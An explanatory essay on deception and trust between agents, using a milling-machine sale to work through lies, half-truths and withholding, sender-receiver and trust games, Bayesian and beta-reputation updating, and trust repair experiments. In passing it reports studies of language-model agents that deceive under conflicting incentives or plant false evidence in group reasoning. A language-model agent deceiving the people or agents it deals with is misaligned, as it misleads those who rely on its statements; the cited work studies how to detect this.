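# Detected deception and trust between agents: how agents model each other's possible dishonesty

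## Lies, half-truths, withholding and trust: the basic terms

Agents that act on what others tell them must judge how honest those others are. An agent is a person or program that forms beliefs and acts on them, and its counterpart is the other agent, whose honesty it is judging. Economists study the problem with games played for small sums of money, psychologists with negotiations and ratings, and computer scientists with populations of interacting programs. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, called trust a fundamental concern in large open systems, where conditions are uncertain and keep changing. The programs now include language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the messages and actions.

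Suppose a buyer agent wants a used milling machine, and a seller agent has one with a worn bearing. The machine cuts well for about an hour and then overheats. The buyer can't see this from the outside, so it asks whether the machine has any faults.

If the seller has never run the machine for longer than ten minutes, it may believe the machine is sound and answer that there are no faults. This is an honest mistake. If the seller knows about the bearing and gives the same answer, it is lying. It could instead reply that it cut steel on the machine this morning without any trouble, which is true because the job took only ten minutes. This is a half-truth, and psychologists call the practice paltering. If the buyer never asks about faults, but remarks that the machine looks sound and starts discussing delivery dates, a seller that knows about the bearing may discuss delivery too. This is withholding,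 which many people call lying by omission.

| | What the seller tells the buyer | True? | Does the seller believe it? | Does the seller mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The machine has no faults | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | The machine has no faults | No | No | Yes |
| Half-truth | It cut steel this morning without trouble | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding | Nothing about its condition | – | – | Yes |

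In each case, the buyer ends up with the same false belief and the same bad machine. An honest mistake and a lie can use identical words, so a buyer that later finds the worn bearing needs evidence of what the seller knew to tell which it was. Checking whether the seller's statements are true won't reveal a half-truth, which is literally true, or withholding, where the seller says nothing about the bearing.

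In *Artful Paltering*, a paper reporting experiments on how people use and judge half-truths, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) point out that withholding works only if the buyer already holds the mistaken belief or fails to ask. They cite an earlier simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault. A half-truth doesn't depend on either condition, because the seller can volunteer it. Rogers and colleagues also treat omission as involving no attempt to influence beliefs. That seems too generous to the seller of the milling machine, which keeps quiet so that the buyer's belief will last.

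### Deceiving without lying, and lying without deceiving

Deception is an intentional attempt, by any means, to make another agent believe something false. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a similar definition to cover software as well as people. Under this definition, a deceiver tries to make a target believe something the deceiver takes to be false, in pursuit of some further goal. The main alternative, from philosophy, defines deception by a long list of effects, such as causing a false belief, letting one persist, or keeping someone from a true one. In its broadest form, this alternative does not require intent, so the seller's honest mistake would count as deception.

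According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), "deceive" normally implies success in everyday usage, so a seller whose story the buyer rejects has deceived nobody. In *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007), the economist Matthias Sutter separates the intention to deceive from the outcome and studies the intention. An agent deciding whom to trust has good reason to do the same, because a clumsy attempt that fails is evidence about the seller's character much as a successful one is, and it is often the only kind the buyer notices.

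Lying is narrower. On the traditional definition, a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation tries to protect a comrade by telling his guards that the man is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied, but the guards' belief about where to look was true. A statement can also be a lie if the listener doesn't believe it.

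Some philosophers go further and say that lying does not require an intention to deceive. In their standard example, a dean punishes only students who confess, so a student denies cheating while knowing that the dean knows he cheated. Thomas Carson calls this a lie because the student vouches for something he believes is false. Critics answer that nobody can vouch for a statement that both sides know is false. Either way, the dean is not misinformed, and the lies that matter to a buyer are the ones a seller wants it to believe.

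The traditional definition also rules out lying to a robot, because the liar must believe the addressee is a person who understands. Other philosophers reject that restriction, and anyone who studies programs that bargain with each other has to reject it too. Under the traditional definition, staying silent is not lying unless convention makes the silence a statement. A California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for not raising his hand when questioned, since everyone in the room understood a lowered hand as "no". The seller of the milling machine could likewise lie by leaving a box blank on a sales form where a blank means "no known faults".

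Half-truths and withholding can deceive without any false statement. Actions can deceive without any statement at all. Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. In a double bluff, a speaker deceives by telling the truth and expecting to be disbelieved. In a joke that Sigmund Freud is said to have liked, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so to make him think of Minsk. If Trofim had simply assumed that Pavel's answer was false, the true statement would have deceived him. To plan a double bluff, Pavel needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants. Here he has to represent Trofim's belief that Pavel is a liar.

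### Trust, and what it rests on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense differs from predictability and cooperation. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no one trusts him with bad news. A buyer that pays only after a two-hour test run can do business with a seller it does not trust, because the test removes most of the risk.

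"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" lists three perceived qualities of a counterpart that support trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Competence, goodwill and honesty are close everyday equivalents. Ability is specific to a domain, so a seller may be an expert on milling machines but bad at arranging freight. Benevolence means wanting to do the other agent good for reasons apart from profit. Integrity is wider than honesty. It means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, and it includes fairness and consistency as well as words that match deeds. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list, in which listeners judge a speaker by intelligence, character and goodwill.

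An agent can have some of these qualities and lack others. A seller might answer every question truthfully without caring whether the buyer prospers. Another might wish the buyer well but know nothing about bearings. Mayer and colleagues describe a capable manager who treats other people badly but likes one employee and repeatedly favours her. They leave open whether she should trust him. His goodwill towards her is real, but she may still wonder how long it will be before he treats her badly too.

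What the buyer learns about the seller from the fault in the milling machine therefore depends on whether the seller knew about it. If the seller never knew of the worn bearing, the buyer has reason to doubt its competence and should ask someone else to inspect the next machine. If the seller did know, its expertise in machines makes matters worse, because that expertise helps it choose a convincing story.

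### Two games that measure deception and trust

Much of the evidence on deception comes from the sender-receiver game, in which a sender has information and sends a message, and a receiver must act on it. Sutter ran a simple version with 285 pairs of people in Germany. Of two options, A always pays the receiver more and B always pays the sender more, but only the sender knows the payoffs. The sender must tell the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more than B or that B will earn the receiver more than A. Sending the second message means stating a falsehood for gain. The receiver then picks an option, and both players collect what it pays.

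The payoffs come from an earlier experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in Israel. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) summarises its results. The payoffs below are in dollars for Gneezy's players and in euros for the German players, with the sender's share first.

| Option A pays | Option B pays | False message, Israel | False message, Germany | True message, but sender expects receiver to pick B, Germany |
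|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| 5 and 15 | 6 and 5 | 17% | 35% | 28% |
| 5 and 15 | 15 and 5 | 52% | 59% | 32% |

Receivers were a trusting lot. They followed the message about 80 percent of the time in Israel and 72 percent in Germany.

The last column shows how many senders may have used a double bluff. Sutter asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose, and between a quarter and a third of them had told the truth while expecting the receiver to pick B, the option that paid the sender more. If all of these senders meant to deceive, the share of deceivers in the third row rises from 59 to 89 percent. But some may have told the truth on principle, whatever they expected the receiver to do, and others may have meant well but feared that the receiver would misread an honest message. Sutter also had teams play the game and filmed their discussions.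 The great majority of teams that sent the true message did intend to deceive. A count of false messages therefore probably understates deception in this game, though we can't tell by how much from the individual players' answers alone.

In this version, the receiver learns only what the chosen option paid, not whether the message was true. The game therefore measures willingness to deceive and willingness to believe. An experiment on how people treat a counterpart they have caught deceiving them has to add a stage that reveals the deception.

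The trust game measures reliance instead. One player starts with some money, say 10 units, and may pass any part of it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies this amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much, if any, to send back. If the first player passes 6 units, the second receives 18. If the second player then returns 9, the first finishes with 13 and the second with 9. If the second returns nothing, the first is left with 4. Researchers treat the amount passed as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

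Both readings are approximate. Mayer and colleagues distinguish being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, and a player may also pass money out of generosity or a taste for gambling. The basic game also has no messages, so players can't lie unless an experimenter lets them communicate, as some experiments on the cost of lying do.

### Cheap talk

The messages in the sender-receiver game are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not directly change what anyone earns. They can change earnings indirectly if the receiver acts on them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that whether a rational receiver ignores such messages depends on what the sender wants the receiver to believe.

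They imagine a firm that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way. Her claim then carries no information, and the firm has to rely on its initial belief. In their example, a correct placement is worth 1 to the firm in the demanding job and 3 in the undemanding one, and a wrong placement is worth nothing. The undemanding job therefore has an expected value of 1.5, against 0.5 for the demanding one, so Sally gets the undemanding job even if her ability is high.

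Sally's interests may also partly match the firm's. If she wants the firm to think her somewhat more able than she is, but dreads a job far beyond her, what she says can still be informative as long as it is vague. The firm might learn that she is "good" or "very good" without learning exactly how good. The more their interests diverge, the vaguer she has to be.

The seller of the milling machine is in the second position, because it wants the sale whatever the state of the bearing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives this as a standard case in which no equilibrium is informative. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Even where interests do align, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd between people who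 share a language. They argue that listeners start from the literal meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

People also lie less than the theory predicts. Gneezy compared senders with players who chose between the same options directly, without sending a message. These players' choices took effect 80 percent of the time, to match the rate at which receivers followed messages. In the three payoff conditions, 66, 42 and 91 percent of them chose the selfish option, while 36, 17 and 52 percent of senders lied to get it. Many people seem willing to take the money but not to lie for it. A receiver therefore has a reason to listen even when interests conflict, provided it has some idea of which kind of sender it faces.

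### Types, prior beliefs and Bayes' rule

In game theory, a player's type is whatever private information the player has, and Sally's type is her ability. Researchers who study trust usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a counterpart's lasting disposition, such as being always honest or being willing to lie. Other agents can't observe a type directly, so they infer it from behaviour. An agent's reputation is what others believe about its type, based on its record and on reports.

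Treating an agent as a fixed type is a simplification, because the same agent may lie in one setting and be honest in another. Battigalli and colleagues quote the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who writes that he never lies outside poker but regards lying about a hand he has just played as part of the game. An agent that had watched him only at the poker table would badly underestimate his honesty as a seller of machines.

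Before it has any evidence about a particular seller, the buyer holds a prior belief about the seller's type. People differ here, and Mayer and colleagues treat a general propensity to trust as a stable trait that sets the starting point. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the change that new evidence warrants. It is easiest to use with odds, where 4 to 1 in favour of honesty means a probability of 4 in 5, or 80 percent:

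**odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the seller is honest ÷ probability of the evidence if it is willing to lie)**

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Say that the buyer starts at 4 to 1, and the seller mentions, without being asked, that a guard on the machine is cracked. The buyer reckons that an honest seller would volunteer this 60 percent of the time and a seller willing to lie 20 percent of the time. The calculation is

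4/1 × 0.60/0.20 = 12/1,

which is a probability of 12 in 13, or about 92 percent.

The result depends on the ratio, not on how rare or striking the remark is. If the crack were in plain view, a seller willing to lie would gain nothing by hiding it and might mention it as often as an honest one. The ratio would then be 1, and the buyer's trust in the seller should not change.

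## How far to lower trust after one proven falsehood

Bayes' rule works the same way when the evidence counts against a seller. Suppose the seller told the buyer that a milling machine had no faults, and the bearing seizes on the first afternoon. To decide how far to lower its trust, the buyer first has to establish that the statement was false when the seller made it. It then estimates how often an honest seller would say something false and how often a dishonest one would, which gives the likelihood ratio.

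A buyer can easily skip the first check, which is whether the seller's statement was actually false. If the haulier dropped the machine on the way, the statement was true and the buyer has learned nothing about the seller. A buyer can also mistake a true statement for a false one merely because it contradicts what the buyer already believed. If it wrongly thinks a machine is sound, it will lower its trust in the one seller that warns it about the bearing.

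### One falsehood in numbers

Suppose 80 percent of the sellers in this market are honest, so the buyer starts at 4 to 1. Honest sellers never lie, but they miss things, and 5 percent of what they say is false. Dishonest sellers say something false half the time. The ratio for a false statement is 0.05/0.50, or one-tenth:

4/1 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.4/1,

which is a probability of 0.4 in 1.4, or about 29 percent. That looks harsh when honest sellers also get one statement in twenty wrong, but dishonest sellers produce ten times as many falsehoods.

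Each true statement after that multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, and four of them restore the buyer's trust.

| | Odds that the seller is honest | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the falsehood | 4.00 | 80% |
| After the falsehood | 0.40 | 29% |
| After one true statement | 0.76 | 43% |
| After two | 1.44 | 59% |
| After three | 2.74 | 73% |
| After four | 5.21 | 84% |

The order of the statements makes no difference because the buyer is only multiplying. If the seller makes four true statements first, the buyer's trust rises to 98 percent, and the falsehood then lowers it to the same 84 percent.

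Most of the result hangs on the honest error rate. The next table keeps everything else fixed.

| Share of an honest seller's statements that are false | Belief in honesty after one falsehood | True statements needed to get back to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 3 |
| 5% | 29% | 4 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, one falsehood makes the buyer almost certain that the seller is dishonest, but nine true statements undo this. Each one nearly doubles the odds that the seller is honest, because a dishonest seller lies half the time. In the bottom row, the buyer assumes that honest sellers never err, so a single falsehood multiplies the odds by zero, and they stay at zero whatever the seller does afterwards. Few real sellers are that accurate, so a buyer should be wary of assuming this, even as a convenient approximation.

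These figures also depend on the buyer being certain that the statement was false. If the buyer instead relies on a mechanic who spots 90 percent of false statements but also flags 10 percent of true ones as false, an honest seller would get a bad report 14 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) and a dishonest one 50 percent of the time. A bad report would then lower the buyer's confidence that the seller is honest from 80 percent to about 53 percent, rather than to 29 percent. The drop is smaller because most of the bad reports on honest sellers are the mechanic's mistakes.

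How far trust falls also depends on where the buyer starts. With the same ratio of one-tenth, a buyer at 50 percent drops to 9 percent, and a buyer at 95 percent drops to about 66 percent. Both lose fewer percentage points than the buyer that starts at 80 percent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a related result from tests of language-model agents with a simulated customer. When the customer started with more trust, it detected fewer lies, but its trust fell further over the whole interaction. The customer followed a fixed policy, so the pattern may reflect that policy more than trust in general.

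### When true statements prove little

Trust recovers quickly in this example because the dishonest seller lies so often. A more careful liar might tell the truth 95 percent of the time. If honest sellers err 1 percent of the time, one falsehood lowers the buyer's confidence that the seller is honest from 80 percent to 44 percent. Each true statement then multiplies the odds of honesty by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so it takes about 39 true statements to return to 80 percent.

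If honest sellers err 5 percent of the time, they make false statements as often as dishonest sellers do. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so no record of true and false statements, however long, changes the buyer's estimate of 80 percent.

The buyer can still look at which statements were false. An honest seller's errors should sometimes make the machine sound better than it is and sometimes worse, while a liar's falsehoods will mostly help it sell. If half of the honest seller's errors make the machine sound better, a falsehood of that kind has a probability of 2.5 percent from an honest seller and 5 percent from a dishonest one. The ratio is one-half, so the buyer's trust drops to 67 percent.

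True statements need the same care. A seller that has just lied about the bearing may then give the correct voltage, weight and colour of the next machine. The ratio for each is close to 1, as with the crack in plain view. The four true statements in the first table restore trust only if they concern matters that a dishonest seller would have lied about half the time. Some senders exploit this by telling the truth about small matters and lying only about a large one.

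### Counting good and bad outcomes

Many trust systems do without types and simply count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method of this kind for online markets. If an agent has *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones on its record, the estimated chance that the next will be good is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with no record starts with an estimate of 1/2, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad gets 8/10. The formula comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is, given the record. The estimate is the mean of that distribution.

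Jøsang and Ismail's estimate for a seller with four true statements is 5/6, or 83 percent. One lie lowers it to 5/7, or 71 percent, and five more true statements bring it back to 5/6. This drop is much smaller than the earlier one from 80 percent to 29, but the two aren't directly comparable, because this estimate is the chance that the next statement will be true and the earlier figure was the chance that the seller is honest. A dishonest seller still tells the truth half the time, so the buyer can convert one into the other. The table does this for a seller who makes four true statements and then a false one.

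| Model | Chance that the next statement is true, before the falsehood | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 83% | 71% |
| Types, honest sellers err 5% of the time | 94% | 88% |
| Types, honest sellers err 1% of the time | 98% | 77% |
| Types, honest sellers never err | 99% | 50% |

Counting is sometimes less forgiving than reasoning about types. At an error rate of 5 percent, the buyer that reasons about types loses less trust after the falsehood, because the four earlier true statements had already made an honest mistake the more likely explanation. The buyer that counts reacts the same way whether a falsehood would be normal or extraordinary for an honest seller.

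Counting successes and failures is the right method when each agent has a fixed success rate, which ElSalamouny et al. (2009) describe as the beta model's central assumption. A thermometer that misreads one day in thirty fits this assumption well, and so does a courier who is sometimes late because of traffic. The cause of a failure also matters less if the buyer only wants to know whether to use the next message. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) presents a method for language-model agents to judge their peers on past interactions and filter out both deceptive and hallucinated answers (false statements that a model produces without any basis). The paper also warns that its agents may rely too heavily on peers with good records that later fail or fall under someone else's control.

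Jøsang and Ismail partly address the problem of agents that change by multiplying the weight of old outcomes by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new one arrives. Without forgetting, an agent with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones still has an estimated 50 percent chance of a good outcome, despite its 25 recent failures. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate is about 14 percent. The drawback is that a good agent can never earn full confidence. At 0.9, even an endless run of good outcomes gives an estimate of only 11/12, and a single bad one then cuts it to 10/12.

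People seem to keep counts too, at least when they find out who was right. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, had 123 American adults judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. Before each choice, participants saw how the five experts at a news station had voted, and afterwards they learned the right answer. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations:

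- at the helpful station, each expert was right 75 percent of the time
- at the random station, 50 percent
- at the lying station, 25 percent
- at the biased station, 90 percent when blue was better and 50 percent when green was.

Participants learned to follow the helpful station, give less weight to the random one and bet against the deceptive one. A Bayesian model that kept separate counts for blue and green rounds matched their answers well. Its fit suggested that they expected a new station's experts to be right about 60 percent of the time. They learned about as fast from evidence against a station as from evidence for it, so they showed no clear sign of being unforgiving.

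That does not fit well with the common belief that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may arise only with actors in a social setting. Their stations were abstract symbols with nothing to gain from misleading anyone. Participants still rated the lying station the least trustworthy of the four, even though anyone who reversed its votes could learn as much from them as from the helpful station's.

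In a second experiment, 111 people never learned the right answer and saw only the votes of another panel, whose members were right 75 percent of the time. They were slower to recognize the liar, and in the first half of their rounds with it they did worse than if they had guessed. By the end they had mostly learned to ignore it, but on average they bet against it only weakly. A buyer that can't establish which statements were false should expect the same problems.

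Most participants in both experiments also failed to allow for the biased station's slant. A vote for blue from one of its experts multiplies the odds on blue by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, but a vote for green multiplies the odds on green by 0.5/0.1, or 5, because these experts rarely vote green when blue is better. For the same reason, a seller that admits a fault deserves more attention than one that praises its machine.

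### What a count leaves out

A single count also leaves out why an outcome was bad. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through. A plain count would treat an exposed fraud like this as one bad outcome, the same as a slightly damaged parcel. Jøsang and Ismail let the weight of each outcome rise with the value of the deal, so that many small honest sales can't outweigh a large fraud. But the value of a deal is a poor guide to the seller's motive. An honest seller can make an expensive mistake, and a lie about a five-dollar part may reveal a lot about how the seller would act in a larger sale.

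A record can also show degrees of failure. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that a slightly late delivery is poor cooperation rather than outright betrayal, and Jøsang and Ismail let a buyer score a deal as half good and half bad. Grading failures this way helps with lateness and dented corners, but not with a false statement about a bearing, because there the buyer needs to know what the seller believed.

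One way to avoid the problem is to count lies instead of falsehoods. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), simulated agents talk about one another and keep separate counts of every other agent's honest statements and lies. An agent sometimes "blushes" when it lies. The listener then ignores what the speaker said about the topic, but adds one to the speaker's count of lies. This works because agents blush only when they lie. Buyers of milling machines rarely get such a clear sign that a seller is lying.

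Ramchurn and colleagues separate trust models that learn from outcomes, as counting does, from "socio-cognitive" models, which reason about the other agent's motives. Socio-cognitive models start from knowledge of those motives, which the buyer usually lacks, but it can look for evidence. Suppose that after the falsehood the buyer puts the chance of an honest mistake at 29 percent, then finds a repair quote for the bearing, addressed to the seller and dated a month before the sale. It estimates that such a quote would turn up in 40 percent of cases where the seller had lied, and in 2 percent where the seller had made an honest mistake (the quote might have gone to the wrong department). The odds of an honest mistake fall from 0.4 to 0.02, a probability of about 2 percent. If the buyer instead learns that the seller had booked the machine for a long job of its own the following day, the odds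 should rise, because few sellers would plan a day's work around a machine they knew would overheat.

### A model with three verdicts

Bayes' rule requires error rates, which a buyer may not know. In *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019) instead compare a speaker's claims with what the listener knows about the speaker's knowledge. Their model belongs to formal argumentation, which represents a debate as a network in which some arguments attack others. Roughly, a set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and together attack every outside argument that attacks any of them.

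The example is the end of a game of Mafia, a party game of bluff. Three players remain: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only their own. If two players both choose the third as the killer, the third player hangs and that player's team loses. The civilian guesses aloud that the detective is the killer. The detective then reveals his role and names the killer. The killer responds by claiming to be the detective and accusing the real detective of being the killer.

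To judge the killer's statement, the detective goes through four steps:

1. He sets out two versions of the debate. One contains only what the players have said in public. The other is his picture of the debate as the killer sees it, including the fact that the killer knows his own role.
2. He works out which arguments are acceptable in each. Where a claim conflicts with something he knows to be a fact, the fact wins.
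3. He narrows both results to the statements that the killer has just made.
4. He compares them. In public, the killer stands by "I am the detective" and "he is the killer". In private, he can accept neither.

The verdict is dishonest because there is no overlap. An honest verdict requires an exact match, and the listener must also know that each statement is a fact, because a sincere guess can't be told apart from a bluff. In every other case, the model leaves the verdict undecided. The civilian doesn't know what the killer knows, so can't reach a firmer verdict. The same applies when the speaker seems to have more possibilities in mind than the public statements reveal, which may be withholding, but the listener can't be sure.

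Each player gives every other player a trust score. Judging a player dishonest can't raise its score, judging it honest can't lower it, and an undecided verdict leaves it unchanged. Arisaka and colleagues don't specify how large the changes should be, so the buyer would have to find the amount elsewhere. When the civilian has to choose between two contradictory stories, it sides with the player with the higher trust score. Players don't use the scores to detect deception. If they did, a listener that already distrusted a speaker could count its own suspicion as proof.

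Arisaka and colleagues compare their model with an earlier method that looks for contradictions among a speaker's own arguments. Suppose the civilian listens to the detective, changes their mind and accuses the killer instead. The earlier method classifies this as deception because the two accusations conflict. It fails to detect the killer's deception because he is careful never to contradict himself in public. A liar caught in a contradiction can also claim that both positions were reasonable and that new information changed his mind. A listener who knows nothing about what the speaker knew at the time will struggle to distinguish this lie from an honest change of mind.

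The buyer of the milling machine could reach a verdict of dishonest with the repair quote, but without it the verdict is undecided and the seller's score doesn't change. This protects honest sellers from false accusations, but it seems too lenient if false statements accumulate. With the error rates used earlier, two false statements would lower the buyer's trust in the seller from 80 percent to about 4 percent, even if neither was provably a lie. The model also gives speakers a reason to be vague. If the killer casts doubt on the detective's story without claiming a role, the detective has nothing to contradict and the killer's score doesn't drop.

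### When error looks like deceit, and deceit like error

Suppose a buyer treats every falsehood as a lie and drops the seller at once. An honest seller that errs 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of making at least one false statement in its first twenty. If 80 of 100 sellers are honest, the buyer would drop about 51 of them and practically all of the 20 dishonest ones, so most of the sellers it dropped as liars would be honest.

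Some trust models build in this mistake by assuming that every recorded failure came from a lack of benevolence. Lalieu, Zurek and van Engers (2025) make this assumption for simplicity in *Model of the Influence of External Signals on the Trust*. They estimate an agent's benevolence by how much of its own interests it will give up for someone else. The estimate is halfway between the largest sacrifice the agent has made, which sets the lower limit, and the smallest it has refused, which sets the upper limit.

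Say a seller has made a sacrifice worth 0.2 and refused one worth 0.6, so the buyer's estimate of its willingness to sacrifice is 0.4, midway between the two. The seller then agrees to an early delivery, a sacrifice worth 0.3, but its lorry breaks down. If the buyer records this as a refusal, the upper limit falls to 0.3 and the estimate to 0.25. Under the published formulas the upper limit can only move down, so the seller can't raise it again. If the seller later made a sacrifice worth 0.4, its lower limit would be above its upper one.

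Blaming the wrong agent is particularly easy when agents repeat what others have told them. In the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of language-model agents pooled scattered evidence to recover a set of facts. One deceiver with a key piece of evidence could badly disrupt a group, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating its false evidence after it had left. An agent that punished whoever stated the falsehood would then punish honest agents. In Bayes' rule, this repetition raises the probability that an honest agent says something false. If a broker faithfully repeats what a dishonest seller says, half of the broker's statements may be false without being evidence that the broker is a liar. The paper recommends keeping first-hand evidence separate from repetition and tracing where each claim came from.

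Errors can also spread without any deceiver. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim from one language-model agent can become a false consensus as others repeat and endorse it. Three agents that state the same falsehood may therefore reflect only one original mistake. A buyer that treated them as three independent errors, each with the ordinary 5 percent probability, would judge all three agents far too harshly.

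The opposite mistake, taking deceit for error, harms the buyer more slowly. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that honest sellers get 30 percent of their statements wrong, and a dishonest seller makes twenty statements, ten of them false. Each falsehood multiplies the odds that the seller is honest by 0.3/0.5 and each true statement by 0.7/0.5, so the buyer's estimated probability of honesty falls from 80 percent to 41 percent. With the correct error rate of 5 percent, it would have fallen to 13 percent after two falsehoods and two true statements.

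Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study insiders whose announcements move asset prices. The insiders' information is imperfect, so even honest ones are sometimes wrong, and the public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake. The paper shows that a dishonest insider can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Many early designers of multi-agent systems made deception even easier by assuming that other agents were benevolent. *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies* calls this assumption hazardous in open systems and has each agent model the others from their behaviour.

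In their own experiments, researchers can often check directly whether an agent knew its statement was false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* counts a false statement as deception only in rounds where the agent has passed a check that it knew the truth. A buyer usually can't test a seller this way after the event, but it can ask the seller beforehand to state in writing when it last ran the machine and for how long. If the seller later says something false about overheating, that record will make it much easier to tell whether the seller was lying or mistaken.

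## What a discovered lie costs beyond the harm done, and what repairs it

A buyer that loses money on a worn-out milling machine has reason to avoid the seller whether or not the seller lied about its condition. To measure how the lie itself affects trust, an experimenter has to treat two groups equally badly, lie to only one of them, and compare how far each group's trust recovers.

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, did this with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. Each played seven rounds of a trust game, with one unseen partner throughout. In every round the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, in which case it tripled to $18. The partner was fictitious and followed a script, returning nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in each of the other five. Participants who kept their money still found out what the partner would have returned, so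 everybody saw the same behaviour.

The partner lied in handwritten notes. Half of the participants read before round 1 that the partner would return $12 if they passed, and before round 2 that the partner would "really return $12 this time". The other half got a sheet on which the partner had ticked a box declining to write. Before round 3, the partner had one more chance to send a note. Depending on the group, the partner promised to return $9 in every round, apologized for trying to take so much, did both, or wrote nothing.

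The table shows how much the lies and the later promise changed the probability that a participant would pass the money, according to Schweitzer and colleagues' fitted model. All figures come from groups that received no apology.

| Round | $9 returns seen so far | Effect of the lies, with no later promise | Effect of a promise, with no earlier lies | Effect of a promise after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
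| 3 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.58 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.15 | +0.35 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.36 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Long run | – | −0.37 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

In round 3, the lies made no difference because the partner had returned nothing for two rounds, which had already badly damaged trust in both groups. Once the partner started to return money, people who had received no false notes went back to passing, but those who had received them did so only partially. Under the model, about 89 percent of people pass in the long run if the partner never lied, compared with about 52 percent if it did.

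A promise worked very well on people who had heard no lies, but it mostly sped up the recovery of trust. By round 6 they had seen the partner return $9 three times and hardly needed the promise. Earlier lies reduced the promise's initial effect of 0.58 by 0.51. The apology did little for anyone. Among people who had heard no lies, it added 0.06 in round 3 and 0.02 in the long run, neither distinguishable from zero.

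Lying paid at first. Averaged over all the groups on each side, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds and a silent one $8.53, because more people passed their money to the liar. In rounds 3 to 6, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the silent partner $6.48. The liar was about $7 ahead after two rounds but then earned about $2.50 a round less than the silent partner, so three rounds of good behaviour used up its lead. A partner that expected to leave sooner would have earned more by lying.

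### Does trust "never fully recover"?

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. That is a strong claim to rest on seven rounds, and it depends on the shape of a curve. For rounds 3 to 6 their model is

log-odds of passing in round *r* = *a* + *A* − *B* × e^(−*d*(*r* − 3)),

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, *a* is the participant's own readiness to pass, *A* is the group's ceiling, *B* is how far below the ceiling the group starts in round 3, and *d* is how fast it climbs. As the rounds go by, the last term shrinks to nothing and the group settles at its ceiling. The long-run fall of 0.37 is the gap between two such ceilings, converted into probabilities.

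The formula assumes there is a ceiling. It estimates each group's ceiling, starting point and speed from four rounds of decisions, and people made the last of those decisions after seeing only three good returns. The long-run figure has a standard error of 0.17, so the true fall could plausibly be anything from about 0.04 to 0.70. The estimated fall of 0.36 in round 6 is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.07. Round 7 doesn't help, because the experimenters announced that it was the last and passing dropped for that reason.

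Bayes' rule would often also predict incomplete recovery after three good rounds. In the earlier example of a careful liar, trust took about 39 true statements to recover. A participant who saw the partner that way would still have been wary in round 6 and might have trusted the partner again by round 40.

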